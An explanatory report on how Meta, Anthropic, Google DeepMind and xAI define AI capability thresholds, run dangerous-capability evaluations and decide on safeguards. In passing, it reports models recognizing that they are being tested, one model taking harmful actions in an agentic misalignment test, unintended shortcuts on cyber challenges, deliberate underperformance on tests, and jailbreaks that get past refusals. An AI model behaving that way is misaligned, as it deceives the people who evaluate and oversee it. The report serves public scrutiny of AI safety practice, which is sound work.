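# How Frontier AI Companies Apply Their Published Risk Thresholds, and How Outsiders Can Check

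## What the policies promise and how a threshold becomes a decision

A frontier safety policy describes the dangerous abilities an AI company watches for in its most advanced models and the steps it promises to take when they appear. A company need not put expensive protections around a model that can do little harm. But once a model can, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before it releases the model, and sometimes before it trains the model further. The level of ability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold. The protections, called safeguards, are filters against misuse, limits on access, monitoring of what users do, and security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy could run without the company's filters.

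METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates these policies to 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the concept. Anthropic adopted the first one that September. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California now requires the largest developers to write and comply with one.

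The twelve policies share a name but differ in content. METR found deployment safeguards and some form of accountability in all of them, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven companies committed to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. This is worrying because a threshold does little if weak testing can make every model appear to fall below it. The dangers the policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

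### Where to draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body that several of these companies founded, compares four ways of setting a threshold: by computing power, risk, capability and outcome.

Computing power is the easiest to measure, because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many arithmetic operations it will take. But compute is only loosely linked to danger, because better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less of it. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta claims its model Muse Spark matches its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, on less than a tenth of the compute. A threshold set at the compute used to train Llama 4 Maverick would have missed Muse Spark. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that compute is at best a way to pick out models for closer study.

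At the other extreme, a company or regulator can set a risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. Aviation authorities do this when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This kind of threshold addresses risk most directly, but nobody can yet use it well for AI. Frontier AI has no record comparable to aviation's long history of failures that engineers understand, and its worst cases have never happened.

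Capability thresholds fall between the two. They describe something a model can do, which testers can at least partly examine before release, and which bears some relation to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum calls them an effective compromise and reports that they have become the most common choice. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports the same for biological risks. The Forum represents companies that have to follow these thresholds, so convenience is no doubt part of the appeal, but the reasoning is sound. Capability thresholds are vague, however, and usually use an adverb where a risk threshold would need a number.

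To set an outcome threshold, a company lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, writes threat scenarios that could lead to them, and judges how much a model would help someone carry one out. Meta adopted this approach in February 2025. In practice it differs only slightly from using a capability threshold, because Meta still has to test capabilities to judge the scenarios.

### From sentence to decision

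Whichever kind of threshold a company picks, it has to make a series of choices between publishing the threshold and releasing a model. These choices are unusually easy to follow in Meta's rules for cyberattacks, because the April 2026 version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, includes some numbers.

A threshold begins with a threat scenario. In one of Meta's, an AI system helps attackers compromise a network with ordinary defenses at much lower cost than they could without frontier AI, causing mass casualties or major financial loss. Meta includes only scenarios that are plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up gradually can therefore fall outside the policy, however large it grows, in which case Meta leaves it to other internal processes.

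The choice of baseline in a threshold's wording matters as much as the adverb. Most thresholds concern uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Companies define those other tools differently. In the policies METR compared, OpenAI measured help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI as its baseline. A company that instead used today's internet, including chatbots, could find little uplift in a model that would be flagged under either of those baselines.

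No company can stage the scenario, so it needs a test that stands in for the threshold. For network attacks, Meta starts with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the simple exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and stops there. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High, holds back the deployment, and moves on to harder tests on networks of several machines. In Meta's example, one complete break-in that sets off no alarms is enough for a High rating.

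The 75% mark is an alert threshold, set below the real threshold to trigger closer study. This is sensible because a model that fails easy exercises almost certainly cannot run a serious attack, but one that passes needs further testing to show whether it can. However, the inference depends on the quality of the exercises, and Meta does not explain why it chose 75%.

Any such result also depends on elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to draw out a model's best performance. Testers find more capability when they give the model ten attempts instead of one, better tools, or a larger reasoning budget, or when they use a version without the training that makes it refuse. Meta commits to most of these methods, and to extra training on dangerous subjects if it might release the weights. A newer difficulty is that models often recognize when they are being tested. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness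 Report* discloses that Muse Spark had the highest rate of this awareness that the testing firm Apollo Research had observed. Meta's follow-up found that the awareness affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous capabilities.

Someone then makes the determination, the formal decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk make it. The evidence seldom settles the question for them. When evidence is inconclusive, a company can make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as over the threshold because it cannot rule out the danger, even though it has not shown that the danger exists.

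A High rating obliges Meta to add safeguards and check that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". That check requires a second judgment, and the same two officers can approve the release. In Meta's one example of a sufficient result for biology, the model must refuse or safely answer questions that could help someone develop a biological weapon at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of tricks to get around its refusals. A model could therefore answer up to 60% of the questions unsafely when testers use those tricks and still meet this criterion, although Meta can set a higher standard for more capable models and does not rely on refusals alone.

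The last step is publication. Most companies release a system card with each model to report its tests and the company's determinations; Meta's equivalent is a preparedness report. Outsiders depend heavily on these documents, but the company chooses what goes in them. Meta reserves the right to redact trade secrets, and it withholds the full details of its biological safeguards, saying that disclosure would weaken them. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders can't judge the full set of safeguards.

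### Meta's threshold, before and after April 2026

In the first version of its policy, Meta (2025) reserved its Critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which the glossary defined to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, objected that nobody could tell how to apply this, for example when a rival's model or a small group of human experts could do the same job. Read literally, the definition excludes any model with such a substitute, so the threshold would be nearly impossible to cross in a market where several companies release similar models within months of each other. The Center also complained that a model had to show all the abilities a scenario required, so decisive help with one hard step would not count.

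Oddly, crossing the threshold could also lead Meta to revise it. If a model appeared to enable a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found some, it would add them to the policy as new scenarios and test the model again, and the model's rating could then drop to High. The procedure is defensible, since a threat scenario covered only part of the path to catastrophe, but it gave Meta considerable discretion just when the policy was supposed to constrain it.

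Meta replaced this text with a version dated April 7, 2026. The main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Label: "Stop development" | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Label: "Develop with Mitigations" |
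| High | The model gives "significant uplift" toward a scenario but does not enable it. Label: "Do not release" | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Label: "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate | No significant uplift. Label: "Release" | No substantial contribution. Label: "Deploy" |

Models can cross the new threshold more easily, and the labels for those that do are milder. The milder labels are a smaller change than they seem, because even in 2025 Meta planned to reduce a High model's risk to moderate, presumably to release it, and to hold back a Critical model only until Meta found adequate mitigations. Still, the old version's default was "stop", which no longer appears in the new one.

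Meta's new wording only partly specifies the actors. The biology and chemistry scenarios name them, such as "small cells of low or moderate skill actors", but Meta never defines moderate skill, and the cyber scenarios name no actor at all. The baseline is a bigger problem because it is inconsistent. Meta lists only outcomes that are out of reach for people "without access to general-purpose AI", yet it defines an uplift study, which would measure how much a model helps, as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". The gap between these baselines widens with every model release, since each new model adds more to what people could do without AI, though it may add nothing to what they could already do with last month's models.

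Meta says a model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor" in the outcome, but this doesn't specify how much help counts. Meta also leaves open what evidence it will use. It states that it has no fixed set of evaluations, and for biology and chemistry it gives no score at which a model becomes High. Only the consequence of a High rating is reasonably firm. Meta may not deploy the model until the two officers judge that its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

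Meta applied the new wording at once. It launched Muse Spark on April 8, the day after the date on the new policy, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the two together. In the biological and chemical tests, the model did far better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta also tested it on "bottlenecks", the steps in acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon where people usually fail. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the bottlenecks for chemical threats, compared with 53.3 for an openly available model that Meta does not name. On those for biological threats, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and the other model 56.3. Both scored 92.0 on those for carrying out an operation.

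Given those figures, Meta could have pointed to the open model and argued that, under the 2025 wording, Muse Spark enabled nothing uniquely, and perhaps that it gave no significant uplift over existing AI either. Under the 2026 wording, Meta concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution, and rated the unprotected model High. However, it states this finding with different degrees of confidence within the report. Meta writes in the abstract that the model was "likely reaching" the High level, in the summary of results that it could not rule this out, and in the section on governance that the model had demonstrated the capabilities in question. The consequence is the same in each case, but the three statements differ on what the tests established.

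With safeguards in place, the product built on Muse Spark refused 98% of the weapons-related questions in the test where Meta had set its 80% mark, and the two officers signed off on a rating of "moderate or lower". Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers an updated model, keeps the High rating for biology and chemistry before safeguards and adds that Meta could not rule out High for cyberattacks either. The score on a standard collection of capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%, though the updated model solved only 0.5% of a harder set of attack scenarios. Meta again judged that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate, and it released the model to outside developers in July.

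### Following a policy and having a good one

Whether a company did what its policy required is a separate question from whether the policy was strict enough to keep people safe. A company can keep every promise in a weak policy, or break a promise in a strict one without making its model any more dangerous. A compliance review addresses only the first question, by checking whether the company ran the tests, whether the right people signed, and whether the safeguards were in place on the day of release. An audit, in which an independent party with access to non-public information verifies stated claims or standards, can address either question, depending on which claims or standards the auditor checks.

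Meta's criteria for the risk that people lose control of an AI system also include a limit of 50% on a test called Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions while working on its own in a simulated setting. The limit applies only to models that have passed certain tests of ability. According to Meta, Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while the competing models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0%. Meta had tested Muse Spark at regular intervals during training and published the limit on the day of the launch, so its staff very probably knew the model's approximate score when they chose 50%. A compliance review would find nothing wrong with that score, but it wouldn't establish whether a limit of 50% protects anyone. Three months later, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1% on the same test.

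## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold and Claude Opus 4

Almost a year before Meta rated Muse Spark High because it could not rule out the danger, Anthropic made the same kind of decision about Claude Opus 4. It released the model on May 22, 2025, under stronger safeguards than it had used before, and said it did not know whether the model needed them. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described the launch as the first real test of the company's policy.

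### The wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) labels this threshold CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model over the threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and theft of its weights. Anthropic's models before Claude Opus 4 had all run under the lighter ASL-2 protections.

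An appendix to the policy adds some of the details missing from this sentence. Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding, up to a year, and no specialized expertise at the start. The appendix also changes "and" to "or", so help with obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon is enough. Under a literal reading, a model that helped greatly with production but not at all with deployment would cross the threshold in the appendix but not the one in the main text.

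Neither passage quantifies "significantly". Anthropic says in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Instead, it keeps a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

In a brief on biosafety thresholds published ten days before the launch, the Frontier Model Forum found a similar threshold in the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It calls this shared standard "non-expert uplift". The companies describe the level of uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that each developer has to judge how much help is too much. The companies also disagree about who counts as a non-expert. Anthropic considers a science degree a "basic" background, while Microsoft calls a person with one a "medium-skilled actor". The Forum sees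 some merit in a fixed baseline year like Anthropic's but warns that it may prove too rigid in the long run.

### The tests

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A model that fails a rule-out test is probably below the threshold, as with Meta's simple capture-the-flag exercises. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, which is much harder and usually requires a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, so it had few ways to show that a strong model was dangerous.

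Anthropic ran its own tests only for biology. For chemical weapons it relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes, and for nuclear and radiological weapons on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives the company only high-level results. The published scores therefore cover one of the four kinds of weapon in the threshold's name. These are the main ones:

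| Test | Line set in advance | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial with human participants | At most 2.8 times the control group's score: acceptable. At least 5 times: significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50%: ruled out. Above 80%: ruled in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above the line |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on at least 27 | 17 |
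| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Evading DNA suppliers' screening | Complete the whole task at least once | Not completed |

These results were mixed. Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on one virology task and landed between the two lines on the other. It beat the experts on the questions with images, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had judged to be safely below the threshold, so that test was no longer informative. On the weapons questions it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic had little confidence in the grading. Biosecurity staff from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. This roughly matches the Frontier Model Forum's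 brief, which said that a single evaluation will rarely settle the matter and that nobody yet knows which combination would.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model it released at the same time, shows how much it relied on judgment. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, also between the two lines, where Anthropic's scheme calls for additional evaluation. Anthropic still left it under ASL-2, because Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and because it helped people less in the uplift trial. That reading is plausible, but the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the one it released.

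### The uplift trial

The trial matched the threshold's wording more closely than any other test, because it measured what people could do with the model's help. Such trials were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the six other companies it covers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms and put them in groups of 8 to 10. They had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte then graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps.

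The control group scored an average of 25% (±13 points), and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% (±13 points). Anthropic reports the ratio of the two scores as 2.53. The rounded scores give 2.52, so Anthropic presumably divided the unrounded ones. The group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, for a reported ratio of 1.70, and the ratio for the older Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53.

Opus 4 was therefore only just on the acceptable side of the 2.8 line. It would have reached the line if the group using it had averaged 70%, or if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. With so few people in each group, one or two unusually good or bad plans could have made that difference.

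Anthropic does not explain in its account of the trial what the 13 points stand for, and the uncertainty in the ratio depends on what they mean. If they describe the spread of individual scores, a standard calculation puts the true ratio between about 1.7 and 3.7, with 95% confidence. If they are a 95% margin on each group's average, the range widens to about 1.4 to 4.4, and if they are standard errors, it is wider still. Even the narrowest range includes 2.8, so the trial could not establish whether Opus 4 was above or below that line. Under the second reading, the range for Sonnet 4 also reaches about 3.

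If a perfect plan scores 100%, no model could have reached the alarm line of 5 in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and the highest possible ratio was therefore 4. Anthropic also set an alternative alarm line of 0.8 for "raw uplift", which it does not define. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, Opus 4 reached 0.38, and the most any model could have reached was 0.75. The trial could therefore have reassured Anthropic, but it was very unlikely to give a clear alarm.

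Two days of writing also differ greatly from a year of laboratory work. Anthropic calls written exercises much weaker proxies for real attacks because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. It still applied similar thresholds, which it considers conservative because help with a plan probably overstates help with a weapon. Every participant, with or without Claude, also had at least one critical failure. A score of 63% is a share of the rubric's points, not a 63% chance of success.

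An outsider can check Anthropic's division and compare the result with the thresholds, but cannot recalculate the averages, because Anthropic did not publish the individual scores or the rubric. Anthropic also withholds some other thresholds and results that it considers too sensitive to publish, though it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Some secrecy is clearly right given the subject, but publishing the individual scores would not help anyone build a weapon.

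### Acting as though the model had crossed

Anthropic's policy requires the company to make a convincing case that a model is far enough below the threshold. If it can't, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make this decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy.

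Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 met Anthropic's own definition of acceptable, yet the company concluded that it was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". This was the right decision, given the wide uncertainty and the results of the other tests. But Anthropic treated the 2.8 threshold as one consideration among several rather than as a rule, and an outsider who knew only the threshold and the score would have predicted the opposite decision.

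The tests may not have mattered much to the outcome. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, says that the company's policy allows this and that it may remove the protections if it later concludes that the model is below the threshold. That makes the step sound more voluntary than it was, because Anthropic's own rule required ASL-3 once the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

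The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get past a model's refusals and would let someone extract help over many steps. It also paid outsiders to find such tricks, monitored use after the fact, and exempted some vetted organizations from the filters. To protect the model's weights, it added more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve any employee's access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

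A precautionary designation like this mainly lets a company release a model without waiting for studies that might take many months. If Opus 4 did turn out to be dangerous, the protections would already be in place. Anthropic also got to practice running them before it was certain that it needed them. The drawbacks were extra computing costs, which Anthropic calls moderate, and some wrongly blocked requests from legitimate users such as biologists. These drawbacks are worth accepting if the threshold protects against a pandemic.

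The designation is hard to fault because Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule out the danger from Opus 4 in May 2025. It did not conclude that the model was safe, which could later prove wrong, or that it was dangerous, which it would have had to justify. Later findings about the model therefore cannot refute Anthropic's claim, though critics can argue that the company should have tested the model harder or protected it better.

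It also becomes harder to tell whether the company has kept promises that depend on a model reaching a level. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. After the launch, Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of releasing a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised. A reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken a promise if it had only treated the model as having reached ASL-3.

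Anthropic later acknowledged part of this problem when it explained its rewrite of the whole policy, describing a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case". OpenAI has since made its own precautionary designation, for cyberattacks.

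Precaution of this kind also works only when the stronger safeguards exist. Anthropic had not yet specified the safeguards for a model over the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programs, so it could not apply them to Opus 4 as a precaution. It still had to show that the model was below that threshold, and its evidence for this was thinner. One outside expert questioned the model for two days, and the model scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational tasks. A set of "creative biology" questions had no clear pass mark. Anthropic concluded, probably correctly, that the model was far from the threshold, but it described its work on this threat as preliminary.

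### The insiders of May 14

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. The standard requires the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights, including attempts by criminal groups and its own employees. The previous version explicitly excepted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, extends the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

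Anthropic calls this a minor revision in its log of policy versions. In the policy, it argues that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argues that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights do not change the risk much. It adds that the dangers at its threshold for automated AI research generally don't depend on theft either.

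Critics doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic did not disclose how many employees the exception covers, and it could be a large share of the technical staff, since the company's business is training models. Criminals also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its employees may not be secure against criminals either. The argument about jailbreaks is also incomplete, because Anthropic can patch a jailbreak but can't recall stolen weights. If a thief published them, many people would have the unguarded model that Anthropic is worried about.

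The timing raised a different suspicion, that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and lowered it just before it took effect. There is no public proof of this, and outsiders had no way to find out. The policy allowed temporary measures, so the company may have complied throughout, and the rule requiring a second person's approval gave some protection against insiders regardless of the standard. Outsiders could raise the objection only because Anthropic published the change and its reasons. A compliance review that used only the text in force on launch day would not examine why the standard had changed.

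### A more exact threshold for novel weapons

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it replaced the two CBRN thresholds with one for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and one for novel ones. It committed to keep at least ASL-3 protections for both. The threshold for novel weapons, in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was again a matter of whether a model could "significantly help". On May 26, 2026, Anthropic reworded it. The new text, which also stands in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is much more specific:

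| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "Threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | Substitute for a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
| With which steps | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole path from design to deployment |
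| Compared with what | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The biggest improvement is in how the threshold describes the amount of help. "Significantly" doesn't specify an amount, but experts in the field can use evidence to argue about whether a team would still need to recruit a rare specialist. In principle, testers could give a capable team the model and see where the team gets stuck.

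According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of company documents, Anthropic presents the rewording as a clarification and not a change of substance. That is hard to accept, because the new text makes the threshold easier to cross in one way and harder in another. It lowers the scale of harm from "far beyond" COVID-19 to "comparable", but requires the model to replace a specialist along the whole path. A model that doubled an expert team's chance of success, but still left the team needing a specialist for one step, would probably have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the May one. Anthropic still names no test or score that would show a crossing, and states that it cannot yet give that kind of detail in advance.

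Anthropic did not revise the threshold for non-novel weapons, the successor to the one it could not rule out for Opus 4, in the same way. That threshold still depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic no longer specifies the 2023 baseline or the year of effort that once helped define that phrase.

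## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and xAI's benchmark limits

Google DeepMind and xAI both tied their decisions more closely to test results than Anthropic did. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, describes dangerous capability levels in words and sets alert thresholds below them. The August 2025 policy of xAI, the company behind the Grok models, made release depend on two numbers. According to METR, xAI and the smaller company Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other companies with policies.

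### How Google's alerts work

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm "at severe scale". No test measures that directly, so when Google DeepMind (2024) announced its framework, it promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to notice when a model was approaching a level.

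Google needs an alert threshold because it tests models at intervals, and a model could be safely below a critical level at one assessment and past it by the next. The threshold has to be low enough to flag any model that might cross in between. How low depends on how fast models improve. If, for example, a critical level corresponded to solving 80% of some set of tasks, and scores rose by 15 percentage points between assessments, the alert threshold would have to be 65% or lower.

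Google DeepMind does not publish the actual margins between its alerts and the critical levels. According to version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets alerts "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress makes the margin too thin. An alert can draw on expert opinion as well as scores. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the margin is wide enough for the current pace of progress.

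Google allows for a different kind of error when it decides whether a model has reached the critical level itself. It adds a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests and threat models. If it cannot rule out that a model is at the level, it makes a precautionary designation, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. An alert is weaker, since it means only that a model might reach the level before Google next checks.

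An alert alone requires Google to do fairly little. The company must assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyze the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards, but if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by changing what triggers one. An alert does not block a release, and Google does not have to tell a regulator about it.

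Reaching a critical level has firmer consequences. If a model reaches one of the misuse levels, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google may release it outside the company only after an internal body accepts a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The February 2025 version of the framework named the councils that would review Google's response to an alert. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer learn from the policy who decides.

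Google may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a competitor's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. The argument is reasonable for any single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

Version 3.1 added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, and it raised the security standard for the misuse levels to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google only recommends this higher standard, and may accept a lower one if its security matches what other companies apply to similar models. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, overstates the standard by describing it as a commitment.

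### The alerts from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks in 2025 without reaching the critical level. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a result of this kind. At the time, Google's framework defined the critical level as cutting the cost of a major cyberattack to a tenth or less. In September 2025, Google replaced this with its current definition, "sufficient uplift", removing one of the few numbers in any company's capability thresholds.

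The change affected the next major model, which Google assessed under the new wording. These are the main results from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025):

| Danger | Main tests | Gemini 3 Pro | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 12 hard challenges on single skills; 13 complete simulated attacks | Solved 11 of the challenges and none of the attacks | Reached |
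| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Question sets, attempts by experts to extract help, outside testers | Accurate, but seldom new or detailed enough to help much | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Study with 610 people, some of whom read flashcards instead of talking to a model | More persuasive than flashcards on most measures, but not measurably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
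| AI research | Five programming tasks that take people several hours each | "Substantially below" the alert | Not reached |

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's critical levels. Its cyber evaluation is the clearest example of how it gets from scores to such a conclusion. Google staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into phases, and asked specialists what each phase cost and how much of it AI could take over. An outside company then helped them build challenges that test the skills involved, such as finding information about a target or writing an exploit for a known flaw. The model got between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded once.

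The Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 hard challenges, so 11 was a large jump. The model solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly and counted them. Counting them was cautious, and Google deserves credit for disclosing the shortcuts.

The case that the model was still below the critical level is weaker. It rests on preliminary results from the 13 newer challenges, which required the model to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Gemini 3 Pro completed none. That is good evidence that it could not run a serious attack on its own, though 13 is a small number. If the challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a score of zero would still be compatible with a model that could complete about a fifth of such attacks.

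But the critical level is about uplift, and a model can help an attacker a great deal without carrying out the whole attack. Google writes that partially automating the key skills can reduce the resources an attack requires. A model that handles 11 of 12 hard steps, with a person connecting them, might already cut costs considerably. Google's experts may have considered this when they reviewed the results, but the company gives no estimate of how much Gemini 3 Pro would reduce an attacker's costs, although its cost model was meant to inform that judgment.

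Google also does not give the score that triggers the alert. In one passage, it says Gemini 3 Pro "continues" to meet an alert threshold that the Gemini 2.5 models had already reached. In another, it says the rise from six challenges to 11 took the model above the threshold. The threshold could therefore be below six or between six and 11, depending on the passage. Meta, by comparison, publishes its 75% mark for capture-the-flag exercises.

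The alert threshold for biological and other weapons raises a different problem, because one model reached it and a later one did not. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, was the first to reach it. When Google released the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on August 1, 2025, it could not rule out that the model was at the critical level. After further analysis, Google decided that the model was not, but it has published only that conclusion. Three months after the card's release, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold.

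Gemini 3 Pro was at least as capable in biology as earlier models. It did significantly better on a standard set of questions about laboratory work, and about as well on a test of troubleshooting in virology. But Google had changed its method, which now estimates the additional harm a model would cause in the real world instead of looking mainly at its capabilities. Google calls this "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It may well be right, since knowing the answer to a laboratory question is very different from being able to grow a virus. However, an alert is supposed to come early, and one based on evidence of likely harm will tend to come later than one based on capability.

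Google had other evidence on weapons. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training but gave less trained users little help, and sometimes made them do worse. Other testers rated its potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear matters as "moderate", the second of four grades. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, run by Panoplia Laboratories, but it does not report them, and the trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google kept its safeguards for weapons in place, so the change of method had little immediate effect on users. The change matters more for later models, because Google has stopped an alert by changing its method and could do so again.

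ConductAtlas reproduces part of the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which Google reports a further rise in cyber capabilities and again concludes that the model reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. By then, several models in a row had met the cyber alert, so meeting it was no longer very informative. Google can use its harder challenges to signal when something new has happened, but only if it sets a new alert on them.

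Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google released the model only to a limited group on September 30, 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's help with weapons against both the critical level and the new, lower tracked level. It also examines whether the model recognized the tests and deliberately did badly on them. This is an improvement, because a model that hides its abilities could stay below every alert threshold.

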